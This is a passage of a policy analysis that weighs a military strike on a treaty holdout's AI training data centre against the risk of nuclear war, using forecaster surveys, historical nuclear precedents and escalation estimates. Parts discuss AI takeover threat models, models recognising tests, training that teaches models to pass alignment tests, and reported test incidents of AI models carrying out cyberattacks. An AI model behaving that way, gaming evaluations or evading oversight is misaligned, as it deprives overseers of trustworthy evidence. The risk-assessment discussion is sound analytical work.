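The gap of 8 points by 2100 is not a reliable upper limit on what slowing AI down could achieve, because forecasters who imagine slow progress are probably also imagining that powerful AI is hard to build, and bombing a data centre does not make it any harder. The forecasters' question also differs from the one the coalition faces. It counts any disaster that kills more than about 800 million people, far fewer than the 5 billion that Shulman and Thornley assume for a full-scale nuclear war, but it leaves out a permanent loss of human control that kills few people.

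A much larger survey covers researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, although the 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025. The 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round gave a median probability of about 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Opinions varied widely, with 38 per cent of respondents putting the chance at 10 per cent or more.

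The answers also depended on the wording. Researchers who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power gave a median of 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen, so these estimates are rough. Yet if extinction is 1.6 times as bad as a nuclear war, the 5-point difference is equivalent to 8 percentage points of war risk.

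### Why experts and forecasters disagree

The disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters over AI risk first became clear in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

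Part of the gap is probably due to selection, because someone who fears AI is more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for elections and border clashes, but superintelligence has no close precedent.

A follow-up in 2023 had 11 people from each side of the argument work through it together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The organisers chose the participants for their disagreement, so 20 per cent is not a typical expert's view. Neither group moved far towards the other, which suggests that the gap was more than a misunderstanding.

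The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would eventually do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly the harm would come. If the danger builds up over centuries through many different systems, a strike that destroys one training run would hardly reduce it.

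In 2025 the organisers of the original tournament checked some of its short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, especially the superforecasters. This is a reason to discount their confidence that AI will stay weak, but it is less useful for judging whether powerful AI would kill people. The organisers also found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected.

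In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from its first round about AI's effect on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters expected a larger effect than they had nine months earlier.

### What present systems reveal

The 2026 evidence about real AI systems is better than anything the 2022 forecasters had, but it mostly concerns systems that are too weak to cause the catastrophe in question. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its own models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of a series of security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests. The rating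 covers the risk of a model tampering with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the assessment's section on misaligned models in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was indeed low. It thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave much less credit to their training or to Anthropic's safeguards. It considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report.

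Current AI models may be safe, but that is little evidence that much more capable ones will be. A researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and one who thinks the risk is 1 per cent could therefore both accept METR's conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as developers make it larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

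Better measurement might narrow the range, but the methods hardly exist yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. A good score on a company's alignment tests may only show that training has taught the model to pass them.

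Estimates of the danger from superintelligence still rest mostly on argument. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and finds that its case depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. If a catastrophe requires the bad answer to all three questions, someone who gives each bad answer a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, arrives at a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe. Reaching 95 per cent requires an average of more than 98 per cent for each.

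Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that if a superintelligence outclassed humanity as badly as a modern army would outclass cavalry from 1825 (their comparison), it would both defeat its developers' safety measures and win the fight that followed. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. He argues that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make a takeover harder, and that billions of other AI agents might hinder it. He also doubts that there will be a sudden jump from systems weak enough to study safely to the first one able to kill everyone. Without such a jump, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

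The events of 2026 bear most on Kraus's third question. Companies detected and published several incidents of AI misbehavior, whereas in the book's takeover story hardly anyone notices it. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. These events are mild evidence against the story, but they don't show that developers reacted strongly enough, or that a more capable system's misbehavior would be as easy to detect.

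A reasonable person could still put the chance that superintelligence leads to catastrophe almost anywhere between about 1 and 90 per cent.

### From the danger to the building

The AI risk removed by a strike is roughly the product of three probabilities:

AI risk removed = r × s × g

A strike reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by r × s × g, where r is the chance that the holdout's project would cause a catastrophe if left alone, s is the chance that bombing stops the project, and g is the chance that stopping it prevents the catastrophe rather than delaying it. If r is 20 per cent, s is 80 per cent and g is 25 per cent, the strike reduces the risk by 4 percentage points. If g is zero, the strike doesn't reduce the risk at all, however dangerous the project was.

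The value of r for a particular run may be far below the danger from superintelligence in general. Scher and colleagues put the next closest developer a couple of years behind the United States and China. A holdout that far behind would spend its first years of illegal training on systems no more capable than ones the two countries had already built and survived, so the first large run it started, if bombed, would very probably have been harmless.

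The coalition can't easily wait for the fatal run, because nobody knows which one it would be. Scher and colleagues set their limits low for that reason. Waiting also gives the holdout time to collect chips, train engineers and build shelters. But an early strike reduces risk almost entirely by preventing later runs, so its benefit depends on how long the holdout takes to recover.

### How long a limit on computation lasts

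Even a ban that everyone obeyed would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The table shows how the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations would weaken if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year.

| Years after the limit begins | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run from year 0 | What a new 10²⁴ run is worth in year-0 operations |
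|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

If the computation needed to train a given system falls to a third each year, then after five years a developer could stay within the limit and train a system that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. Training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit. A developer could legally match that model in about eighteen months. In a little over four years, a developer could use fewer than 10²² operations to train a system that initially required the full limit, and the draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10²².

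By the same arithmetic, a training run that takes 4,000 H100 chips today would take about 16 in five years, working for the same length of time. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so a run that small could take place within the limit. An attacker can't bomb the computers without knowing which building they are in, so strikes on data centres are useful only while dangerous training needs large ones.

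The draft would slow this erosion by restricting research into better training methods. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods. If methods improved threefold a year, it would fit under the limit in about six years. If the restrictions cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, that would take 17 years. But the restrictions would be hard to enforce against a holdout, whose researchers need only laptops and a modest number of chips for much of their work. The coalition could also keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to inspect smaller and smaller computers.

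AI might instead raise the rate. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic expects self-improving AI to start becoming a problem when progress reaches twice its earlier pace, and thought its models had not yet caused that doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public can't check this very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the pace did double, the requirement would fall ninefold a year, and the 10²⁷ system would fit under the limit in about three years.

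### Osirak and Iran

No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop AI training, so the best evidence on delay comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, removing Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the attack also led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, which was much larger and, unlike the reactor, not under international inspection. The programme enriched uranium, a slower and more difficult route, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

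Iraq never built a bomb, because it lost the 1991 Gulf War and inspectors then dismantled what they found. Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid can fairly say that it gained ten years, which turned out to be enough. Critics can say that Iraq might not have seriously pursued a bomb without the raid. On either account, a war and an inspection regime that Israel could not have foreseen finally stopped the programme. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor is a better precedent for supporters, since Syria did not rebuild it.

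The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were far larger, yet estimates of the delay still ranged from a few months in an early American intelligence assessment that leaked to as much as two years in a later Pentagon assessment. The attacks destroyed a lot of equipment, but the attackers lost track of the most important material. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States was fighting Iran again less than a year later.

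A holdout's equivalent of the missing uranium would be a saved copy of its partly trained model. The copy would fit on a few disks, and any competent developer would keep one at another site. Engineers who survived the attack would also still know how to train the model. So bombing the data centre would destroy the chips and power equipment, but the project might not have to start over.

In another way, AI programmes may be easier to set back than nuclear ones. Iraq could build its own enrichment equipment, but hardly any country can make advanced AI chips. A coalition that controlled the supply could refuse to replace the chips it had destroyed, so a holdout that had relied on imports might need longer to recover than the one to five years that *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates. The holdout would have strong reasons to smuggle chips, spread them over many small sites and assign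 its best researchers to training methods that need fewer chips, much as Iraq turned to a route to a bomb that was harder to detect.

### What the time is worth

Whether a delay prevents a catastrophe or only postpones it depends on what happens in the meantime. People might solve alignment or persuade the holdout to join the ban, or a more cautious government might take power there. The table assumes a constant chance each year that one of these things removes the danger, and shows the share of the danger removed by the time the project recovers, which is g in the formula.

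| Chance each year of removing the danger | 1-year delay | 3-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |

The table implies that the people most worried about AI may have less reason to support a strike than people who are less worried. Those who put the chance of catastrophe very high usually do so because they think alignment is extremely hard, and if it is, a few more years of research will probably not solve it. If someone puts the danger from the holdout's project at 95 per cent and the annual chance of removing it at 1 per cent, a strike certain to cause a three-year delay would remove less than 3 points of AI risk. For someone who puts both the danger and the annual chance of removing it at 20 per cent, the same strike would remove nearly 10 points, more than three times as much.

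Yudkowsky and Soares hold a view close to the first person's. Kraus quotes them as claiming that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If so, it is hard to see how three years would help. They can answer that they never meant to stop after three years. Scher and colleagues expect that a ban might have to last for decades, and the coalition could strike again whenever the holdout rebuilt.

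Repeated strikes delay the project for longer, but each one risks war again. Suppose the project carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and each strike delays it by three years and has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. Three strikes would delay it by nine years and carry a total war risk of 49 per cent, or somewhat less if the danger passes before the coalition needs all three. If each year of delay has a 5 per cent chance of removing the danger, the strikes would cut the risk of extinction by about 18 percentage points. If extinction is 1.6 times as bad as the war, that reduction justifies a war risk of only about 30 per cent, so the campaign would do more harm than good. If the annual chance is 20 per cent, the strikes would cut the risk of extinction by about 43 points, which justifies a war risk of nearly 70 per cent, so the campaign would be worth it.

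A better argument for the pessimists is that the strike protects the ban. If the coalition ignored one open breach, other states might restart their own projects, and the danger would come from all of them. Suppose ignoring the breach gives the ban a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, and a collapse brings a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the ban survives, the holdout alone poses a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, or 3 per cent after a strike. If the strike also cuts the chance of collapse to 10 per cent, it lowers the total risk from 22.5 to 6.7 per cent, a fall of about 16 points. Only a small part of that fall comes from stopping the holdout's own project.

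But this assumes the strike would hold the coalition together. Members who thought the attack illegal or reckless might leave, and states that had kept to the ban might decide they needed hidden data centres and nuclear weapons. If the ban is as likely to collapse after a strike as without one, the strike in this example removes 1 point of risk.

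## How likely a strike is to end in nuclear war

Even a strike that kept the ban from collapsing would not be worth the risk if it was likely enough to start a nuclear war. The evidence on this is also all indirect. The most useful evidence comes from attacks that governments considered and dropped, and attacks that nuclear-armed states have suffered without using their nuclear weapons.

The break-even examples so far mostly assumed a war that kills 5 billion people. A strike could also lead to a single nuclear explosion over empty sea, or to an exchange of a few weapons. Some nuclear exchange is therefore more likely than a war that kills billions. A holdout with only a few dozen warheads might be unable to start a war that large.

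### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

In the early 1960s the United States considered destroying China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. President Kennedy's arms-control chief recalled him musing about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to do it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that in December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan to bomb the sites with conventional weapons. They also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets, probably because the conventional plan needed so many flights.

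In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, compared the options and thought an attack on China's nuclear sites would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. American intelligence might not have found every site, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. He had earlier concluded that a Chinese bomb would change little, because American forces were so much stronger. The Soviet Union would not take part, and President Lyndon Johnson, who faced an election and wanted no war with China, decided against attacking alone. China tested its first bomb that October. It used uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected, which showed that they had misunderstood the programme.

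This is weak evidence about nuclear retaliation, because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But it shows that a government can have many other reasons for holding back, some of which would not apply to the coalition. Robert Johnson thought the world might accept an attack if China were openly flouting a worldwide arms-control agreement, which is roughly what a holdout would be doing, and the coalition would already include America's main rival. Lyndon Johnson could also hold back because he could tolerate a Chinese bomb, whereas a coalition that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would not see it the same way.

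By 1969 China had a few nuclear weapons, and this time the Soviet Union considered an attack. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) describes how Soviet officials responded to fighting on the border by asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. One diplomat asked an American official over lunch in Washington.

Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. They probably wanted the questions to reach Chinese leaders and frighten them into negotiating. They also had good reasons not to attack. American analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and Soviet leaders feared an endless ground war against a country of 700 million people. They worried much less about China's nuclear forces, which consisted of fewer than ten missiles and a handful of bombers.

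The threat got China to agree to talks, although the two sides took more than a decade to reach a conclusive settlement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). But Chinese leaders then became convinced that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October they had fled Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so.

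This is the closest case to the coalition's threat, because one nuclear-armed state was threatening to destroy another's most important strategic programme. The threat got China to agree to negotiate, which supporters can cite as a success, but the coalition would be asking for more, since the holdout would have to give up the programme itself. The threat alone also frightened China's government into steps that made accidental war more likely.

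### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

China and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons when they fought on their border in 1969. On 15 March about 2,000 Chinese soldiers fought Soviet troops, who had at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles, over an uninhabited river island. Neither side used nuclear weapons. But both had little to lose on the island, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a strike on a programme it thinks vital.

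India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and seized mountain posts. India drove them back in about two months and ordered its air force to stay on its own side of the line. That limit may have helped keep the war small, but the coalition could not observe a similar one, because its aircraft or missiles would have to enter the holdout's territory.

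In May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets well inside Pakistan, even though Pakistan's ambassador to Russia had just said that his country would answer an attack with all its power, conventional and nuclear. By the fourth day India had hit an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan replied with conventional weapons and announced a meeting of its nuclear command authority, which a minister later said had not taken place. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day. This is a fairly good precedent for ignoring a nuclear threat, but India was not trying to destroy anything that Pakistan thought essential to its future, and both governments could stop after four days and claim victory.

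Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, has come under attack more often. Egypt and Syria attacked its forces in occupied territory in 1973, and Iraq fired about 40 missiles at its cities in 1991. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024, and hundreds more missiles after Israel attacked it in June 2025. One of the 2025 missiles wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, a leading research centre, so that attack was a little like a strike on an AI project. Israel used no nuclear weapons in any of these wars. In the recent ones, though, it had little need to consider using them, because it had good missile defences and much stronger conventional forces than its attackers.

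Ukraine's attacks on Russia are the most relevant precedent, and Russia answered them with conventional weapons. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded the Russian region of Kursk and held part of it for months. On 1 June 2025 drones hidden in lorries attacked several Russian air bases and, by American estimates, destroyed about ten military aircraft, including bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine has also bombed strategic industry in Russia, including a drone factory more than 1,000 kilometres from the border and a plant in Bryansk that makes electronics for missiles.

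Russia put up with the loss of nuclear-capable bombers to Ukrainian attacks, but that is only limited evidence that a strike on a data centre would not lead to nuclear war. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have been preparing to disarm Russia. Its attacks also built up over years, so Russian leaders had time to get used to them. Russia had plenty of conventional ways to hit back at Ukraine, but it would be the weaker side in a conventional war against the United States and China together, and weaker states have more reason to rely on nuclear threats.

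### Data centres in the Gulf war

Iran first attacked Amazon's data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with it. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates. Iran also claimed to have targeted Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, but this is doubtful. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls the intended target unclear. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

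On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the centre held salary records for Iran's armed forces, and that on the same day an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites that Iran planned to attack. According to an account from Georgia Tech, there was another drone attack on Amazon in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day.

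On 3 April, a Revolutionary Guards officer threatened to destroy OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (TNW, 2026). A ceasefire soon followed, but by September the war showed no sign of ending, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon announced that month it could not recover the data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline.

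Nobody used nuclear weapons in response to these attacks, but that is not very reassuring, because the buildings stood in countries without nuclear weapons and the war had already begun for other reasons. The attacks show how quickly a list of targets can grow. They may also have made the next attack more dangerous, because they prompted calls for a stronger response. CSIS's Emily Harding wants the United States to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself, and to meet the first test of that policy with "decisive force". If other governments see their data centres in the same way, a strike on one will be harder to present as a limited act.

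### From a strike to nuclear use

A strike would lead to nuclear war most directly if the holdout carried out its threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib argue that a nuclear threat is credible only if the state making it cares enough about the matter to risk being destroyed in return. They think an American threat to retaliate for an invasion of US territory is credible, but a threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea probably is not. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment likewise said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the danger arises when a state's territory or the survival of its government is at stake.

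Bombing a data centre falls somewhere in between, because it violates the holdout's territory without seizing any. A government that saw its AI project as one industry among many would be very unlikely to start a suicidal nuclear war over the loss, but one that expected superintelligence to keep it in power might see the strike as an attempt to overthrow it.

Even if the holdout is bluffing about nuclear weapons, it will probably want to hit back, perhaps at the air bases that launched the strike or at the coalition's own data centres and chip factories. If the coalition then retaliated, the holdout might soon be losing a conventional war against much stronger opponents. Strategists' scenarios for nuclear use often involve a country in that position. The coalition could reduce this danger by declaring in advance that it would attack one building and then stop, if the holdout believed it.

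The holdout might also fear for its nuclear weapons. Aircraft or missiles that can reach a guarded data centre can probably reach missile silos and command posts too, and in the first few minutes its commanders may not know which are under attack. A state with a small arsenal has the most to fear, because it could lose all its weapons in one attack, and it may decide to fire while it still can. Goldstein and Salib describe how a state that feared losing its deterrent to an AI-enabled attack could let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. An announced policy of bombing data centres could have a similar effect, and so raise the risk of an accidental launch even if the coalition never bombed anything.

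Governments often misread each other's limited attacks. Mao meant the ambush that began the 1969 fighting to be a single, contained action that would deter the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders took it as a sign that China had become dangerously aggressive, and responded with a larger attack and then nuclear threats. The coalition would be harder to misunderstand if it followed the draft treaty and publicly explained what it was attacking and why. But a hostile government has reasons to disbelieve the explanation, especially if the attackers are the two countries that would gain the most if it fell behind in AI.

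Finally, a holdout could be using its largest cluster for air defence or missile warning as well as for training AI. By striking it, the coalition might unintentionally disable part of the holdout's nuclear warning system just when the holdout most wanted to know what was coming next. The nuclear strategist James Acton calls the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement", and it can make an attack on one look like an attack on the other. Early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. Data centres make the problem worse because outsiders cannot see what runs in them. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military was using the Amazon sites it hit, and they note that cloud companies can move work between buildings almost seamlessly.

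### What nuclear doctrines allow

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, permits nuclear use after an attack on critical state or military infrastructure if the damage would disrupt Russia's ability to respond with nuclear weapons. It also permits nuclear use if a conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or if Russia has reliable information that a massed force of aircraft, missiles or drones has taken off and is crossing its border.

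Destroying one data centre would not meet any of these conditions unless Russia also used it to run its nuclear forces. But the coalition might need a large raid to get through Russian air defences, and that might meet the last condition before any bombs fell.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. Taken literally, that rules out nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike on any data centre. But some Chinese military writers have discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear use if an enemy attacked nuclear sites or other vital targets with conventional weapons, and many American analysts doubt that China would keep its promise after such an attack.

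The United States has never made this promise. Its 2018 nuclear review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which it might use nuclear weapons could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure. The 2022 review dropped that wording but still allowed nuclear use in extreme circumstances to defend vital interests. US stated policy is therefore more open than China's to answering a conventional attack on the country's industry with nuclear weapons, and vaguer than Russia's about which attacks could lead to nuclear use.

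In this scenario the United States and China are the attackers, so their doctrines matter mainly if the holdout strikes back at their infrastructure or if one of them leaves the ban. For a smaller holdout, North Korea's 2022 law is more worrying than either country's doctrine. It allows nuclear use if a deadly attack on the state's important strategic assets has happened or seems imminent, and a government could easily count its main AI cluster as such an asset.

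Governments write nuclear doctrines partly to frighten people, so doctrines are a poor guide to what leaders will do. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir that warns Russia of incoming missiles. The doctrine then in force allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons after an attack on infrastructure that its nuclear response depends on, but Russia did not use them. A state could also break a promise of restraint. Doctrines do show which attacks a government has considered in advance, and none of the three great powers has published a rule about AI data centres.

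### Forecasts and war games

In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster said 1 per cent. The experts' figure is about a quarter of a per cent a year. At that rate, a strike that raised the chance of such a catastrophe by 10 percentage points would carry as much risk as roughly forty ordinary years.

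A newer survey, published by the Atlantic Council in 2025, found that nearly half of the strategists who responded expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. The figure covers any use at all, and it measures how many respondents expected nuclear use rather than how likely they thought it was.

Neither survey included a question about bombing a data centre. The experts' general forecast of 5 per cent can still give a crude estimate for a single crisis. If that risk came entirely from two severe crises, each would carry a risk of about 2.5 per cent. A strike would probably be riskier than an average crisis, because the coalition would actually have attacked a state that had threatened nuclear retaliation.

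Estimates for particular crises vary widely, even among participants. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear war had been no more than one in a hundred. In *War* (2024), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that American intelligence in 2022 saw a 50 per cent chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops at Kherson. Russia withdrew them first, so the estimate was never tested.

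War games are better at showing why people might use nuclear weapons than how often they would. *Infinite Potential*, by the RAND researchers Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), describes six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. Participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company believed it had already built AGI and wanted government help.

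Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more interested in options that might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about safety preferred an understanding with China, even if America lost some of its lead. This suggests that fear of AI can push officials in opposite directions, depending on whether they fear the technology itself or a rival having it. The exercise was about American decisions, so it did not test how a nuclear-armed state would react to a strike. The exercise that CNAS has recommended would come closer to testing this if someone also played the Chinese leadership.

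Leo Keay has used AI models to simulate nuclear crises hundreds of times, as he describes in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, and has it weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. His scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and one involving the United States, China and Russia in 2035. In these simulations, nuclear use tends to begin when one side is about to lose the conventional war in a region, well before its survival is in doubt. It usually stays limited, and the most common endings are stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

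Keay does not present these results as predictions, and they shouldn't be read as probabilities. The models' training data included writing on nuclear war by the same strategists whose theories the simulations are supposed to test. The results also depend heavily on the design, since models readily used nuclear weapons in earlier simulations at King's College London, which had more abstract scenarios. Still, Keay's exercises with human players also pointed to regional defeat as the most likely trigger. For the coalition, this suggests that the fighting after the strike could be more dangerous than the strike itself.

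### A range from about 1 to 30 per cent

The attacks described above belong to seven separate conflicts: the 1969 border war, the wars of 1973 and 1991, Kargil, the fighting between Iran and Israel in 2024 and 2025, the war in Ukraine, and the clash between India and Pakistan in 2025. None of them led to nuclear use. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear use, there would still have been a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) that all seven stayed non-nuclear. At 35 per cent each, that chance would have been about 5 per cent. The record therefore makes very high risks unlikely, but seven conflicts are too few to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one.

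The table breaks the risk into steps, with low, middle and high guesses for a single conventional strike on a holdout that has threatened nuclear retaliation.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holdout carries out its nuclear threat at once | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| If it doesn't, conventional fighting spreads | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Wider fighting leads one side to use nuclear weapons | 5% | 15% | 35% |
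| The other side replies with nuclear weapons | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| **Chance of a nuclear exchange** | **about 0.7%** | **about 7%** | **about 29%** |

In the middle column, the holdout uses nuclear weapons at once in 5 per cent of cases, and wider fighting leads to nuclear use in another 5.7 per cent (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.15). The total chance of nuclear use is therefore 10.7 per cent, and a nuclear reply follows in 65 per cent of those cases.

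These guesses are rough, but a total far outside this range is hard to defend. A figure well below 1 per cent is justified only if we can be very confident that the holdout is bluffing and that any conventional fighting will stay small. A figure well above 30 per cent is justified only if leaders are quite likely to choose their own destruction over the loss of a building, which none of the governments in these seven conflicts did. The 20 per cent used in many of the earlier examples is therefore possible but fairly pessimistic. Yudkowsky's example of Russia is far outside the range because he stipulated that retaliation was certain in order to test his argument.

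The range is wide mainly because governments choose which attacks to carry out. Suppose that four in five possible attacks on nuclear-armed states carry a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war and the rest carry 30 per cent. Suppose governments can tell the two apart 90 per cent of the time, and attack only when the risk looks low. The attacks they carry out will then have an average risk of about 1.8 per cent, while those they avoid would have had an average risk of about 21 per cent. A historian who looked only at the attacks that took place would badly underestimate the danger of the others.

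This matters for the coalition because its policy is to strike even when the risk looks high. India could choose its targets, and Lyndon Johnson could accept a Chinese bomb rather than attack. A coalition that had promised to destroy every illegal cluster would have much less choice, and any holdout it faced would already have resisted sanctions and threatened nuclear war.

Nuclear threats can also make war seem more likely than it is. They are easy to make and sometimes work, so governments make many more of them than they carry out. Russia has issued repeated nuclear warnings since 2022 without acting on them. A threat of nuclear retaliation is therefore some evidence of danger, but less than it would be if governments made only threats they meant to carry out.

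The figure also depends on who the holdout is and how the coalition attacks. Russia could be fairly sure that most of its nuclear weapons would survive a raid on one data centre, so it would have little reason to fire them in a panic. But any nuclear war it fought could be enormous. North Korea has far fewer weapons but would have more reason to panic. Winter-Levy, whom Kahn quotes, says that knocking out some of a data centre's cooling units can take it fully offline. The risk would be towards the lower end of the range if the coalition fired a few missiles at those units, warned staff to leave and kept aircraft away from nuclear bases. It would be towards the upper end if the coalition first had to destroy the air defences around the holdout's capital.

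## How nuclear war and extinction compare in badness

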